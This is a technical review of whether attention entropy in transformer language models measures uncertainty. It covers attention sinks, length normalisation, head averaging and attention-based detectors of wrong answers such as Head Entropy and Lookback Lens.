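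### An ordinary transformer can compute a variance

All four designs start from the fact that standard attention has no channel for uncertainty. That doesn't prevent training from creating one. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and ordinary layers can compute both parts:

1. A feed-forward network reads a number $x$ at each position and writes $x^2$ into another direction of the hidden state.
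2. A head in the next layer averages both numbers with the same weights, producing $\sum_j \alpha_j x_j$ and $\sum_j \alpha_j x_j^2$.
3. The feed-forward network after that head squares the first average and subtracts it from the second.

Under uniform weights, the conflicting values 3, −1, 3 and −1 have an average of 1, and their squares, 9, 1, 9 and 1, have an average of 5. Subtracting the square of the first average from the second gives 4, the variance that a single head leaves out. Four values of 1 also average 1, but their variance is 0.

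A feed-forward network can easily square a number. In the gated version many current models use, each unit multiplies one linear function of its input by another that has passed through $s(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. Two such units compute a square exactly, since $x\,s(x) + (-x)\,s(-x) = x^2$. The classic version, built from functions of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$, can approximate a square as closely as its width allows. Normalisation rescales $x$ along with the rest of the vector before each step, but the network can still compute a variance relative to that scale.

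Averaging can preserve some kinds of uncertainty without any squaring. Chedid considers values that are probability distributions over the next token. If one position's value is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), another's is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the head outputs (0.65, 0.15, 0.20). This is the correct combined distribution if the weights and values are correct. An average of vectors can preserve a conflict that an average of single numbers would hide, if each possibility has its own direction.

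An ordinary head can also weight positions by reliability. The Bayesian Filtering Transformer does this by adding $\log \bar\lambda_j$, the log of position $j$'s precision, to each score. If the hidden state at position $j$ already contains that number, a standard key matrix can copy it into the key, and a constant entry in the query then adds it to the score. Only relative reliability affects the result, because doubling every precision adds $\log 2$ to every score and leaves the weights unchanged. To preserve the overall level of precision, the model would need a separate signal, such as the weight on a position with a fixed score.

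Kang, Lee and Cheng prove a stronger result for kriging. They construct a transformer whose attention uses kernels instead of the usual softmax scores. Its token vectors contain the known inputs and outputs and a few blank entries for intermediate results. Each attention layer performs one step of an iterative method for solving the kriging equations. The layers run this method twice in parallel, on the known values to get the mean and on the similarities to get the variance. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and a final feed-forward network turns the mean and variance into a full predictive distribution.

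They also found an advantage in dividing by the sum of the weights, the step that discards match quality. Models trained on 64 to 128 data points failed outside that range without this division, but stayed accurate up to 200 points with it. The models with the division also use the sum elsewhere in the layer, so the information isn't lost.

Kang, Lee and Cheng caution that a construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and that ordinary training may not find them. Training can at least produce the right outputs. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) trained transformers on artificial tasks to predict both a mean and its uncertainty, and the models' predictions were close to the best possible.

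## What attention entropy measures

Researchers have proposed attention entropy as a sign of uncertainty because attention spread over many positions resembles indecision. Measuring it takes little extra compute, since the model already calculates the attention weights on every pass. But entropy can't be a strict measure of uncertainty, because a head can attend sharply to a wrong value, as in the four-position example. Heads might still tend to spread their attention when the model is uncertain.

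### Attention as a confidence score

The idea is older than large language models. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, applied it to translation systems built from recurrent networks. For each word such a system writes, it assigns attention weights to the words of the source sentence. Rikters and Fishel expected a good translation to have one or two clear sources for every word, so they penalised scattered attention. If $\alpha_i$ lists the weights behind output word $i$, their "absentmindedness penalty" for $I$ output words is

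$$AP = -\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i} H(\alpha_i)$$

(The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's example scores are negative.) The full confidence score adds two more penalties, one for a source word whose influence is spread over many output words and one for a source word that gets too much or too little attention in total.

The examples make the idea look promising. One system turned a Latvian sentence about 71 traffic accidents into one about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue", which had a penalty of −2.81. A nearly correct translation, "he was a good man with a broad heart", had a smaller penalty of −1.08.

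Human judgments gave it much less support. Native Latvian speakers compared the output of two systems on 200 sentences in each direction. Rikters and Fishel counted the pairs in which the raters preferred the better-scoring translation, subtracted the pairs in which they preferred the other one, and divided by the total. For the absentmindedness penalty, the result from English into Latvian was 0.123, or agreement on 56% of pairs. From Latvian into English it was −0.200, or agreement on 40%, which is worse than chance. Part of the problem was that good translations don't always follow the source word by word, and attention can be scattered when many words have no single counterpart.

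The full score did better as a filter. Rikters and Fishel used it to select the better half of several million machine-translated sentences as extra training data. This raised translation quality by up to 2.22 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, but a filter based on a language model worked better for English into Latvian. Rikters and Fishel warned that a model can be confident and still wrong. Even so, a filter that ranks acceptable translations poorly can be useful if it removes gross failures like the traffic-accident sentence.

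Two years later, the survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (Galassi, Lippi and Torroni, 2019) began with the usual reading, that nearly uniform attention could mean the model failed to find anything useful, either because the input contained nothing useful or because the model couldn't pick it out. But it then speculated that high entropy, or the presence of weights above some threshold, might go with a higher chance of success. These two indicators tend to conflict, since a large weight on one position usually lowers the entropy, and the survey reports no experiment on either.

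High entropy can accompany success, though, when the task requires combining many positions, such as repeated noisy measurements of one quantity. Whether entropy is positively or negatively correlated with success therefore depends on what the head computes.

### Entropy rises with the length of the prompt

Suppose a head always gives half its weight to one token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. With $n$ other tokens its entropy is

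$$H = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log n$$

Suppose an attention head puts half its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Its entropy is 1.84 nats with 11 tokens in total and 4.15 nats with 1,001. The entropy more than doubles, even though the top token gets the same weight in both prompts. The same effect raises entropy for later tokens in a single response, because they have more positions to attend to.

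The usual correction is to divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of visible positions $N$. The result lies between 0 and 1, and uniform attention scores 1 at every length. For other patterns, the correction is too large. The table compares the head above with one that always splits its attention equally among the same four tokens.

| Visible positions | Half on one token: entropy | Half on one token: normalised | Four tokens equally: entropy | Four tokens equally: normalised |
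|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.84 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| 101 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 1,001 | 4.15 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.20 |

As the prompt grows, normalised entropy makes both heads look more focused, although neither has changed the way it distributes attention. The first head's raw entropy rises while its normalised entropy falls. The effective number of positions is steadier here, going from 3.6 to 4.0 for the first head and staying at 4 for the second.

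Normalising entropy can reverse a finding. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a study of how language models learn mathematical reasoning, compared the response tokens with the lowest and highest attention entropy. When it ranked tokens by normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens attended to slightly more distant positions. When it ranked them by raw entropy, the high-entropy tokens attended to more distant positions, partly because tokens with high raw entropy tend to come late in the response, where more distant positions are available. The study also tried keeping only the 256 largest weights and using only the first 512 response tokens. In every variant, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to account for a given share of their attention. This result is close to the definition of entropy, so it confirms that the measure tracks concentration but doesn't connect concentration to confidence.

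### Averaging heads mixes spread with disagreement

Averaging heads before computing the entropy gives two heads fixed on different tokens an entropy of 0.69 nats, although each alone has 0. An identity shows where the extra entropy comes from. For $m$ heads with weights $\alpha^1, \dots, \alpha^m$ and average $\bar\alpha$,

$$H(\bar\alpha) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h} H(\alpha^h) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h}\sum_j \alpha^h_j \log\frac{\alpha^h_j}{\bar\alpha_j}$$

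The first term is the average spread within each head, and the second measures how much the heads differ from one another. The identity has the same form as the split of total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but the second term has no obvious connection with uncertainty. Heads normally specialise, so one head in a layer may attend to the subject of a sentence while another attends to the previous word.

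The second term can be large. If 32 heads each put all their attention on a different token, the average has an entropy of 3.47 nats. The entropy is also 3.47 nats if all 32 heads spread their attention evenly over the same 32 tokens, so you can't tell from the layer average whether the individual heads are focused or diffuse.

### Attention entropy and predictive entropy barely correlate

The most direct test of the weaker claim is whether attention entropy rises when the model is less sure of the next token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* measured attention entropy and next-token uncertainty for 97,995 response tokens from Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It averaged attention across the heads in layer 20, then computed the entropy and normalised it for length. The correlation was −0.19, so the model was slightly more certain of the next token when its attention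 was more spread out. If scattered attention meant uncertainty, the correlation should have been clearly positive. A straight-line fit on one quantity would explain less than 4% of the variance in the other.

To show which tokens break the expected pattern, the paper split the tokens in each response into four groups at the median of each entropy and listed the most frequent words in each group.

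| | Low attention entropy | High attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low predictive entropy** | "need", "number", "equation", "because" | "divide", "minus", "simple", "part" |
| **High predictive entropy** | "Wait", "Maybe", "First", "Then" | "frac", "sqrt", "theta", "However" |

"Wait" and "Maybe" open a new step in the reasoning. Many other words could do this, so the next-token distribution is broad, but attention is concentrated on a few positions. For "divide" and "minus", the next-token distribution is narrow because the calculation so far leaves little choice of operation, but attention is spread over many earlier positions. The word lists illustrate this tendency but don't test it, since the same word can appear in several quarters.

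A training experiment in the same paper shows that the two entropies pick out different tokens, and that the difference affects training. Reinforcement learning normally updates a model on every token of a response. Updating only on the fifth of tokens with the highest predictive entropy gave an average accuracy of 34.35% on four mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as updating on all tokens (34.39%). With the fifth that had the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed and the average fell to 22.10%.

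The correlation is limited evidence because it comes from one model, one layer and one kind of text, and because predictive entropy is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. For example, the choice between "Wait" and "Maybe" is largely a choice of wording, so a head that tracked doubt about the mathematics would correlate poorly with next-token entropy at those tokens.

Averaging over heads could also hide a stronger relationship. If one head's entropy rises with predictive entropy and another's falls, the two effects can cancel in the layer average, and disagreement among heads adds variation that neither head has on its own. The paper states that it contains no head-by-head analysis. Still, the result rules out using a layer's average attention entropy as a stand-in for the model's uncertainty about the next token.

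### How a head does nothing

Many attention heads in trained language models have low entropy because they put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. This has little to do with confidence. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models this token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement of a 15-billion-parameter model, which placed 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average and 83% in one layer.

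The first token is usually a marker that opens the text and has no meaning of its own. It works as an attention sink, and the mechanism takes three steps:

1. Because its weights must sum to one, a head that looks for, say, an apostrophe has to put its weight somewhere even when the text has none.
2. The first position is available to every later token. It can see only itself, so its hidden state doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, and training can reserve it for this job. In most heads its value vector shrinks almost to zero.
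3. When nothing matches, the query gives the first position a much higher score than the others. Most of the weight then multiplies a vector close to zero, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this as a gate. If the sink has weight $a$ and a value vector of zero, the head's output is

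$$o = (1 - a)\sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde\alpha_j v_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-a}$$

The sum is the output the head would have had without the sink, and the factor $1 - a$ scales it. If a sink has a score of 8 and twenty other positions each have a score of 2, the sink's weight is 0.953, so the output is less than 5% of what it would be without the sink. The attention entropy is only 0.33 nats, although the head weights the twenty positions that hold content equally.

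A head can therefore have low attention entropy while retrieving nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes two examples from earlier work. One head in Gemma 7B becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B attends to varied positions in computer code but concentrates on the first position in Wikipedia text. Interpreting low entropy as confidence would mean rating both heads most confident when they are inactive.

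### Why softmax needs a sink

The same paper proves that for some tasks a softmax model has no alternative. In the task it uses, a sequence of random vectors contains one trigger. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of all the vectors up to that point, excluding the opening marker.

The proof for a single attention layer works by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model puts a fixed share of its attention on ordinary vectors at a position where it should output zero. The output can stay near zero for all the random inputs only if the value matrix maps those vectors to nearly zero. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the output must depend on those vectors. Two inputs that differ in one of them would then produce almost the same output, even though their correct averages differ. So as the error goes to zero,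 the weight on the opening marker must approach one at every position without a trigger.

The result for several layers is weaker, because it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer at some position. Attention that replaces softmax with the function $\max(0, \cdot)$ solves the same task perfectly with no sink, because its weights can all be zero.

In this task, a good single-layer model has its highest attention entropy at the trigger. If the trigger is at position 8, the model averages seven vectors there, so its entropy is about $\log 7 = 1.95$. At the other positions, its entropy is near zero. The model's output is correct in both cases, so the difference in entropy doesn't reflect uncertainty.

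### Testing whether the first token matters

If the first token only absorbs spare attention weight, setting its value vector to zero should not affect performance. Fu and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks. When they zeroed the vector in Qwen3-8B only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average, the mean score went from 70.36 to 70.38, so the model doesn't seem to need the first token's value vector in those heads for these tasks.

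When they did this in every head, the mean fell to 64.10. The paper calls that loss negligible, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 75.42 to 50.27. Qwen3-14B lost much less, with its mean falling from 66.91 to 65.90. The first token's value evidently does something useful in heads that attend to that token less heavily, so always ignoring the first token would be too crude.

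Vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, have two kinds of sinks that look alike in a map of the attention weights. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separates them by the length of their value vectors. In DINOv2-G, a large vision model, one group had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other positions. The other group had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same update to every position, which the paper calls broadcasting.

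Fesser and colleagues tested the difference by editing the model. Setting the short value vectors to zero hardly changed the final representation of the image, while replacing them with ordinary value vectors changed it a lot. Setting a broadcast sink's values to zero had a strong effect, but replacing them with the sink's values from a different image had a much smaller one. A broadcast sink therefore does affect the representation, but it adds mostly the same thing for every image. This means that even a sharply focused head with a large output may have retrieved little about the input.

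These editing experiments used images, and language models may work differently, but the arithmetic behind the experiments applies to any softmax head. If a head puts at least 95% of its weight on one position and its output is at most 1% as long as the longest value vector, that position's value vector can be at most about 6% as long as the longest one. The other positions share at most 5% of the weight, which is too little to cancel a larger contribution.

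### Training itself lowers entropy

Sinks need a head that learns to put nearly all its weight in one place. Training favours such concentration even when the task doesn't require it, as Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, prove for a simplified head. The simplified head has a trainable score $a_i$ and a trainable value vector for each position, and training tries to make the weighted average of the values point in a rewarded direction $\beta_*$. Let $s_i$ be the attention weight on position $i$ and $u_i$ the extent to which its value points in that direction. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

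$$\dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_k s_k u_k\Big), \qquad \dot u_i = \gamma\,\|\beta_*\|^2\, s_i$$

where the dots mean rates of change and $\gamma$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls.

The first equation raises the score of any position whose value is better than the current weighted average and lowers the rest. The second improves each value in proportion to the attention it gets. If two positions share the weight equally and have $u_1 = 1.0$ and $u_2 = 0.9$, the average is 0.95, so the first score rises and the second falls. The first position then gets more weight, so its value improves faster, which widens the gap and moves still more weight to it.

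Varre and colleagues show that this feedback continues until one position has all the weight, even though spread-out weights could also bring the loss to zero. This can be slow, because concentration is only guaranteed to grow with the logarithm of training time. In a companion experiment, small softmax transformers trained to continue repeated patterns formed an attention sink, while versions with sigmoid or linear attention and no normalisation did not.

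In this simplified setting, a small difference at the start of training determines which position the head learns to attend to. Even if two positions held equally good evidence, the trained head would attend to only one of them. Its low entropy would then result from how training went, and would not be a reason to trust that position over the other.

The result, however, is about an average tendency. A real head computes its scores from the prompt, using the same matrices for every prompt, so it can't put all its attention weight on one position fixed in advance. Pressure towards low entropy helps explain why trained heads are sharp in general, but not why one head is sharper on some prompts than on others. That variation could still contain a signal about uncertainty.

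### What the weight on the sink shows

A sink with a constant score can restore the information about match quality that softmax otherwise discards. Let the sink have score 0 and value 0, and let $S = \sum_j e^{s_j}$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores at the other positions. Then

$$a = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+S}$$

The formula also gives $S$ from the sink weight, so a weight of 0.2 means $S = 4$. A high sink weight means $S$ is small, which can indicate that nothing matched the head's query. In a head that looks up facts, a high sink weight comes closer to indicating that the fact is missing than any measure of spread does.

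Attention entropy alone doesn't show how much a head retrieves from an ordinary position. If a head can attend only to one such position and the attention sink, and the position's score is 5 higher than the sink's, the position gets 99.3% of the weight and the sink gets 0.7%. If its score is 5 lower, the shares are reversed. The entropy is 0.04 nats in both cases, but the head retrieves almost all of the position's value in the first and almost none of it in the second.

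The later layers receive an output scaled down by the factor $1 - a$, not the weight $a$ itself, and a small output can also come from small value vectors or from values that cancel. The formula doesn't show whether a model uses this shrinkage as a sign of missing information.

Two things complicate the reading. The first is that an ordinary sink doesn't have a constant score. In most models the sink is the first token, whose score $s_0$ depends on the query like any other, and the weight becomes

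$$a = \frac{1}{1 + S e^{-s_0}}$$

A high weight on the sink can then mean either that the other keys matched poorly or that the query strongly favoured the sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, as Fu and colleagues describe them, instead add a learned constant to the softmax denominator. The extra score is therefore the same for every query, and the weight measures $S$ if the constant is known. DeepSeek-V4 also has such a constant, but its first token still attracts substantial attention, so the spare weight is split between the constant and the first token.

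The second complication is prompt length. Because $S$ is a sum, many bad matches can add up to the same total as one good match. If the sink's score is 0, ten other positions with scores of −5 leave 94% of the weight on the sink, while a thousand leave only 13%, even though none of them is a better match. Comparisons of sink weights across prompts must therefore account for the number of positions, as comparisons of entropy must.

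### Measures that separate the sink from the rest

The simplest correction is to leave out the sink, rescale the other weights to sum to one and compute the entropy of those. A standard property of entropy shows how this relates to the uncorrected measure:

$$H(\alpha) = \underbrace{-a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)}_{\text{sink or not}} + (1-a)\,H(\tilde\alpha)$$

The first part depends only on how the weight divides between the sink and everything else. The second is the spread over ordinary positions multiplied by their share of attention, so those positions contribute less to the total as the sink's weight grows. Four example heads, each with a sink and 100 other positions, show this.

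| Weight on the sink | Weight on the other positions | Attention entropy | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 on one position | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 on one position | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 spread over all 100 | 0.43 | 4.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 spread over all 100 | 4.57 | 4.61 |

The head in the third row has low entropy only because of the sink. When the sink is left out of the calculation, its attention to ordinary positions is completely diffuse. But entropy without the sink doesn't distinguish the first row from the second, where the head's remaining attention is concentrated on one position that still gets very little weight. Both the weight on the sink and the entropy of the remaining attention are therefore needed.

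This requires knowing which positions are sinks, and the first token isn't always the only one. Punctuation marks can also attract a lot of attention, but they often collect information from the words before them, so they aren't always empty positions. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for positions with both a high attention weight and a short value vector.

A measure can also do without a list of sinks by weighting each position by what it contributes:

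$$c_j = \frac{\alpha_j \|v_j\|}{\sum_i \alpha_i \|v_i\|}$$

Here $\|v_j\|$ is the length of the value vector. Suppose the sink has weight 0.9 and a value of length 0.02, and two other positions each have weight 0.05 and a value of length 1. The ordinary attention entropy is 0.39 nats. The contributions are 0.15, 0.42 and 0.42, with an entropy of 1.01 nats, so most of the output comes equally from the two other positions. The denominator, 0.118, is also worth keeping, because when it is small the head adds little, whatever the proportions. Discarding it after the division would lose information about scale, as softmax does.

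Weighting by length also misses some effects. Two long value vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. The matrix that follows the heads can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so the length *after* that matrix is a better guide to what reaches the residual stream. A broadcast sink has a value vector of normal length, so length weighting doesn't distinguish it from a token that carries content, even though the sink adds nearly the same vector each time. Detecting it requires checking whether its value vector changes from one input to another.

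Some newer models also have an explicit gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the hidden state and multiplies into each head's output. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3-Next and later Qwen models among them. In the 15-billion-parameter model that Rizwan and colleagues cite, such a gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate can switch off a head whatever its attention pattern, so measuring whether the head contributes requires the gate's value as well as its attention entropy or sink weight. Gates can also change which sinks form. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, a gate reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

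The corrected measures describe more accurately how much a head retrieves and from how many positions, but they still don't depend on whether the retrieved values agree or are true. What a head retrieves may still be related to errors, and trained detectors can learn a different relationship for each head. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, for example, fits a separate coefficient to each head's entropy. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) report in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector given only attention weights relied most on heavily attended tokens with long value vectors, though they caution that they haven't shown the link to be causal.

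## Whether attention patterns predict wrong answers

A layer's average attention entropy barely tracks predictive entropy, and attention sinks give many heads low entropy regardless of the model's confidence. But a detector of wrong answers can treat each head separately. Given enough answers marked right or wrong, a simple statistical model can learn which heads behave differently when the answer is wrong, even if its designer doesn't know what each head does. Such detectors often reach an AUROC above 0.8, but it is less clear what they detect.

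### Head Entropy

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues developed a method called Head Entropy, which they describe in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. It reduces each answer to one number per attention head. At each token of the answer, it takes the head's attention weights $\alpha_j$ and computes

$$r = 1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2} = 1 - \frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $H_2$ is the order-2 entropy and $N_{\text{eff}}$ the effective number of positions. It then averages $r$ over the answer. The result is 0 for a head that always attends to a single position and 0.75 for one that spreads its attention evenly over four. It can't exceed 1, which limits the effect of prompt length.

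Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each of its answers becomes a list of 1,024 numbers. The simplest score is their average, with a higher average taken as a sign of error. The trained version gives each head its own coefficient $\beta_k$ in a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k \beta_k\, \bar r_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes many of them to zero. Ostmeier and colleagues fitted such regressions on 30,000 answers each from TriviaQA (trivia questions), HotpotQA (questions about several Wikipedia passages) and MedMCQA (medical multiple choice). They used two more datasets, on fact-checking and mathematics, only for testing. The table gives AUROC averaged over models and datasets.

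| Measurements used | Regression, same dataset | Regression, new dataset | Plain average, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Entropy | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Final hidden state | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Lookback Lens, from 2024, measures how much each head attends to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. The first version of the Head Entropy paper, from February 2026, gave similar averages of 0.88 on the same dataset and 0.76 on others for Head Entropy, and 0.86 and 0.70 for Lookback Lens.

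The spread of attention predicts errors about as well as the final hidden state on familiar data, and it holds up better on new data. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this advantage. On new data, the hidden-state regression scores 0.739 in the main text, level with untrained Head Entropy, but 0.62 in the appendix. The higher figure matches the score of Head Entropy's own regression on new data.

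### Why the plain average fails on some models

The untrained average of 0.74 combines very different results across models. The score was between 0.80 and 0.82 on three Qwen3 models and 0.73 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the entropy of the output tokens scored 0.72. Yet a regression on the same Llama heads scored 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.86 on HotpotQA, so the heads contained information about errors that the plain average lost.

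Heads that change in opposite directions can explain this. Suppose one head's $r$ is 0.4 on correct answers and 0.6 on wrong ones, while another head's is the reverse. Their average is 0.5 whether the answer is correct or wrong, but a regression with one positive and one negative coefficient separates the answers perfectly. The fitted regressions did give some heads positive coefficients and others negative ones, so a head's coefficient has to be learned from labelled answers.

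The Qwen and Gemma models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't, so text length may contribute to the gap. The models could generate at most 768 tokens, and Qwen3-8B used an average of 505 on reasoning for each medical question. Ostmeier and colleagues removed answers that hit this limit from the training data but kept them in the test data. If those unfinished answers counted as wrong, a score could predict wrong answers partly by tracking reasoning length. An unrelated attention measure showed a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.50 on Llama and 0.69 to 0.77 on the other four models.

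Length doesn't fully explain why attention predicts wrong answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measured how far each head's attention was from uniform, which equals $\log T - H$ for $T$ positions and Shannon entropy $H$. A sparse regression on these values reached 0.84 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, which answers directly. Prompt length, answer length and the number of digits in the answer each predicted correctness little better than chance, or weakly in the opposite direction.

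The signal also didn't depend on a few heads. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest coefficients, AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.872. Many heads evidently carry overlapping information, so a large coefficient doesn't show that the model stores its confidence in that head.

The calibration also comes from the regression. Fitting the constant $b$ makes the average predicted probability equal the share of correct answers in the training data, even if the attention measurements are useless. On grade-school mathematics problems, van Dijk's regressions had an expected calibration error of 0.04 to 0.06. That is good calibration, but the regression learned it from the labels, so it doesn't show that the attention weights were already calibrated.

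### Predicting errors before the answer exists

In its first version, Head Entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.74 using only the question tokens. Those tokens can't attend to the answer that comes after them, so the predictions can't depend on mistakes in the answer. The attention patterns may reflect the model's uncertainty before it answers, or the regression may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

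A detector could predict wrong answers better than chance by identifying only the kind of question. Suppose half the questions are about films, where the model is right 80% of the time, and half are about local history, where it is right 30% of the time. A detector that gives every question on a topic the same score can have an AUROC of 0.75, even though it can't distinguish the film questions the model will get wrong from those it will get right.

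Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. If the score still predicts errors among questions of the same type and difficulty, it reflects more than the question's category. If one model's attention predicts a second model's errors as well as its own, the score probably measures how hard the questions are for models in general. A difficulty score is still useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, but it isn't evidence that a model represents its own state of knowledge.

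A detector can also pick up how a benchmark's answers were written. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured attention entropy at the last token in three models. On HaluEval-QA, a benchmark of true and false answers with supporting text, entropy in the first layer alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. On three other benchmarks, the best layer for each model reached only 0.49 to 0.77.

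The strong HaluEval signal appears in the first layer, where attention weights depend only on the tokens and their positions because no earlier layer has combined information across tokens. The signal is therefore more likely to come from the wording or length of the answers than from what the model knows.

### Does sharp attention mean settled attention?

Ostmeier and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why spread-out attention should accompany errors. They start from the softmax Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each attention weight changes when each score changes slightly:

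$$J = \text{diag}(\alpha) - \alpha\alpha^\top$$

They argue that if the weights would still move easily, training hasn't settled that attention pattern, and an answer that depends on it is less likely to be grounded in the training data. They measure how easily the weights move with the trace of $J$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is $\sum_i \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i) = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i^2$, which is the quantity $r$ above. This identity holds for any attention weights, so the trace always rises with order-2 entropy.

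The trace is only one way to measure the size of a matrix, and others give different answers. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For the softmax Jacobian, its square is

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i \alpha_i^2 - 2\sum_i \alpha_i^3 + \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^2\Big)^2$$

which for uniform weights over $n$ positions equals $(n-1)/n^2$.

| Uniform attention over | Order-2 entropy | Trace | Squared Frobenius norm | Largest eigenvalue |
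|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 positions | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The entropy rises while the Frobenius norm falls. Appendix G of the first version nevertheless equated this norm, also called the Schatten-2 norm, with order-2 entropy unconditionally. The norm does rise with entropy when there are only two positions, but not in general. The later version's trace identity is correct.

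The measures give conflicting results because uniform attention over $n$ positions can change in $n-1$ independent directions, each with a sensitivity of $1/n$. The trace adds these sensitivities, but a single training step changes the scores in only one direction, so its effect per unit of change is at most $1/n$. By that standard, attention spread over 100 positions is much harder to change than attention split between two.

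*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) analyses another measure, the total change in the weights when every score may move by up to a fixed amount. Per unit of score change, this total is 1 for uniform attention, whether it is spread over 2 positions or 100. Spreading attention more widely can therefore make a head more sensitive, less sensitive or neither, depending on the measure.

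All these measures agree on a head that puts all its weight on one position. *Echo* (2026) proves that such a head sends no gradient back to its query, because the Jacobian is exactly zero. The same holds when the weight is on the wrong position, and the head's stability then means that training can hardly correct the mistake through the scores.

Sharpening a head's attention can make it more sensitive to changes in the scores. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) points out that lowering the softmax temperature $T$, which divides every score, multiplies the Jacobian by $1/T$. If two positions have scores that differ by 0.1, the larger weight at temperature 1 is 0.525, and it rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of its score. At temperature 0.1 the weight is 0.731 and the rate is 1.97, so attention is sharper but nearly eight times as sensitive. Scaling up the head's query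 and key matrices can have the same effect. The trace in Head Entropy does not account for this effect because it takes the scores as given.

Ostmeier and colleagues also tested their idea on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They used 1,000 trivia questions paired with their correct answers and compared the results between checkpoints. The trace fell by 0.0035 more on the 10% of questions the model had learned most about than on the middle 80%. The difference was highly statistically significant but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trace didn't rise correspondingly on the 10% whose answers became less likely. The result supports a link between learning an answer and sharper attention. As they acknowledge, the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches each head, which the experiment didn't measure.

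### Where the attention goes

Entropy doesn't depend on which position receives which weight. For example, while a model writes an answer, a head might give 0.8 of its attention to a fact in the prompt, 0.1 to the previous token and 0.1 to another word. If the first two weights are swapped, the fact receives only 0.1 of the attention, but the entropy is the same. A detector that records where attention goes can detect this change. A detector that records how attention changes from token to token can too, for instance when a head that has attended to the previous token throughout an answer suddenly stops.

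Lookback Lens uses the location of the attention. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, give its formula. For each head, it compares the average weight on a prompt token with the average weight on a token of the answer so far:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{answer}}}$$

If a head splits its attention equally between 100 prompt tokens and 10 answer tokens, the average attention per token is 0.005 for the prompt and 0.05 for the answer. The ratio of the prompt average to the sum of both averages is 0.09. A linear classifier then combines the ratios of all heads, on the premise that a model is more likely to make things up when it attends little to the prompt. But an attention sink at the first token counts as part of the prompt, so a head that retrieves nothing can have a high ratio.

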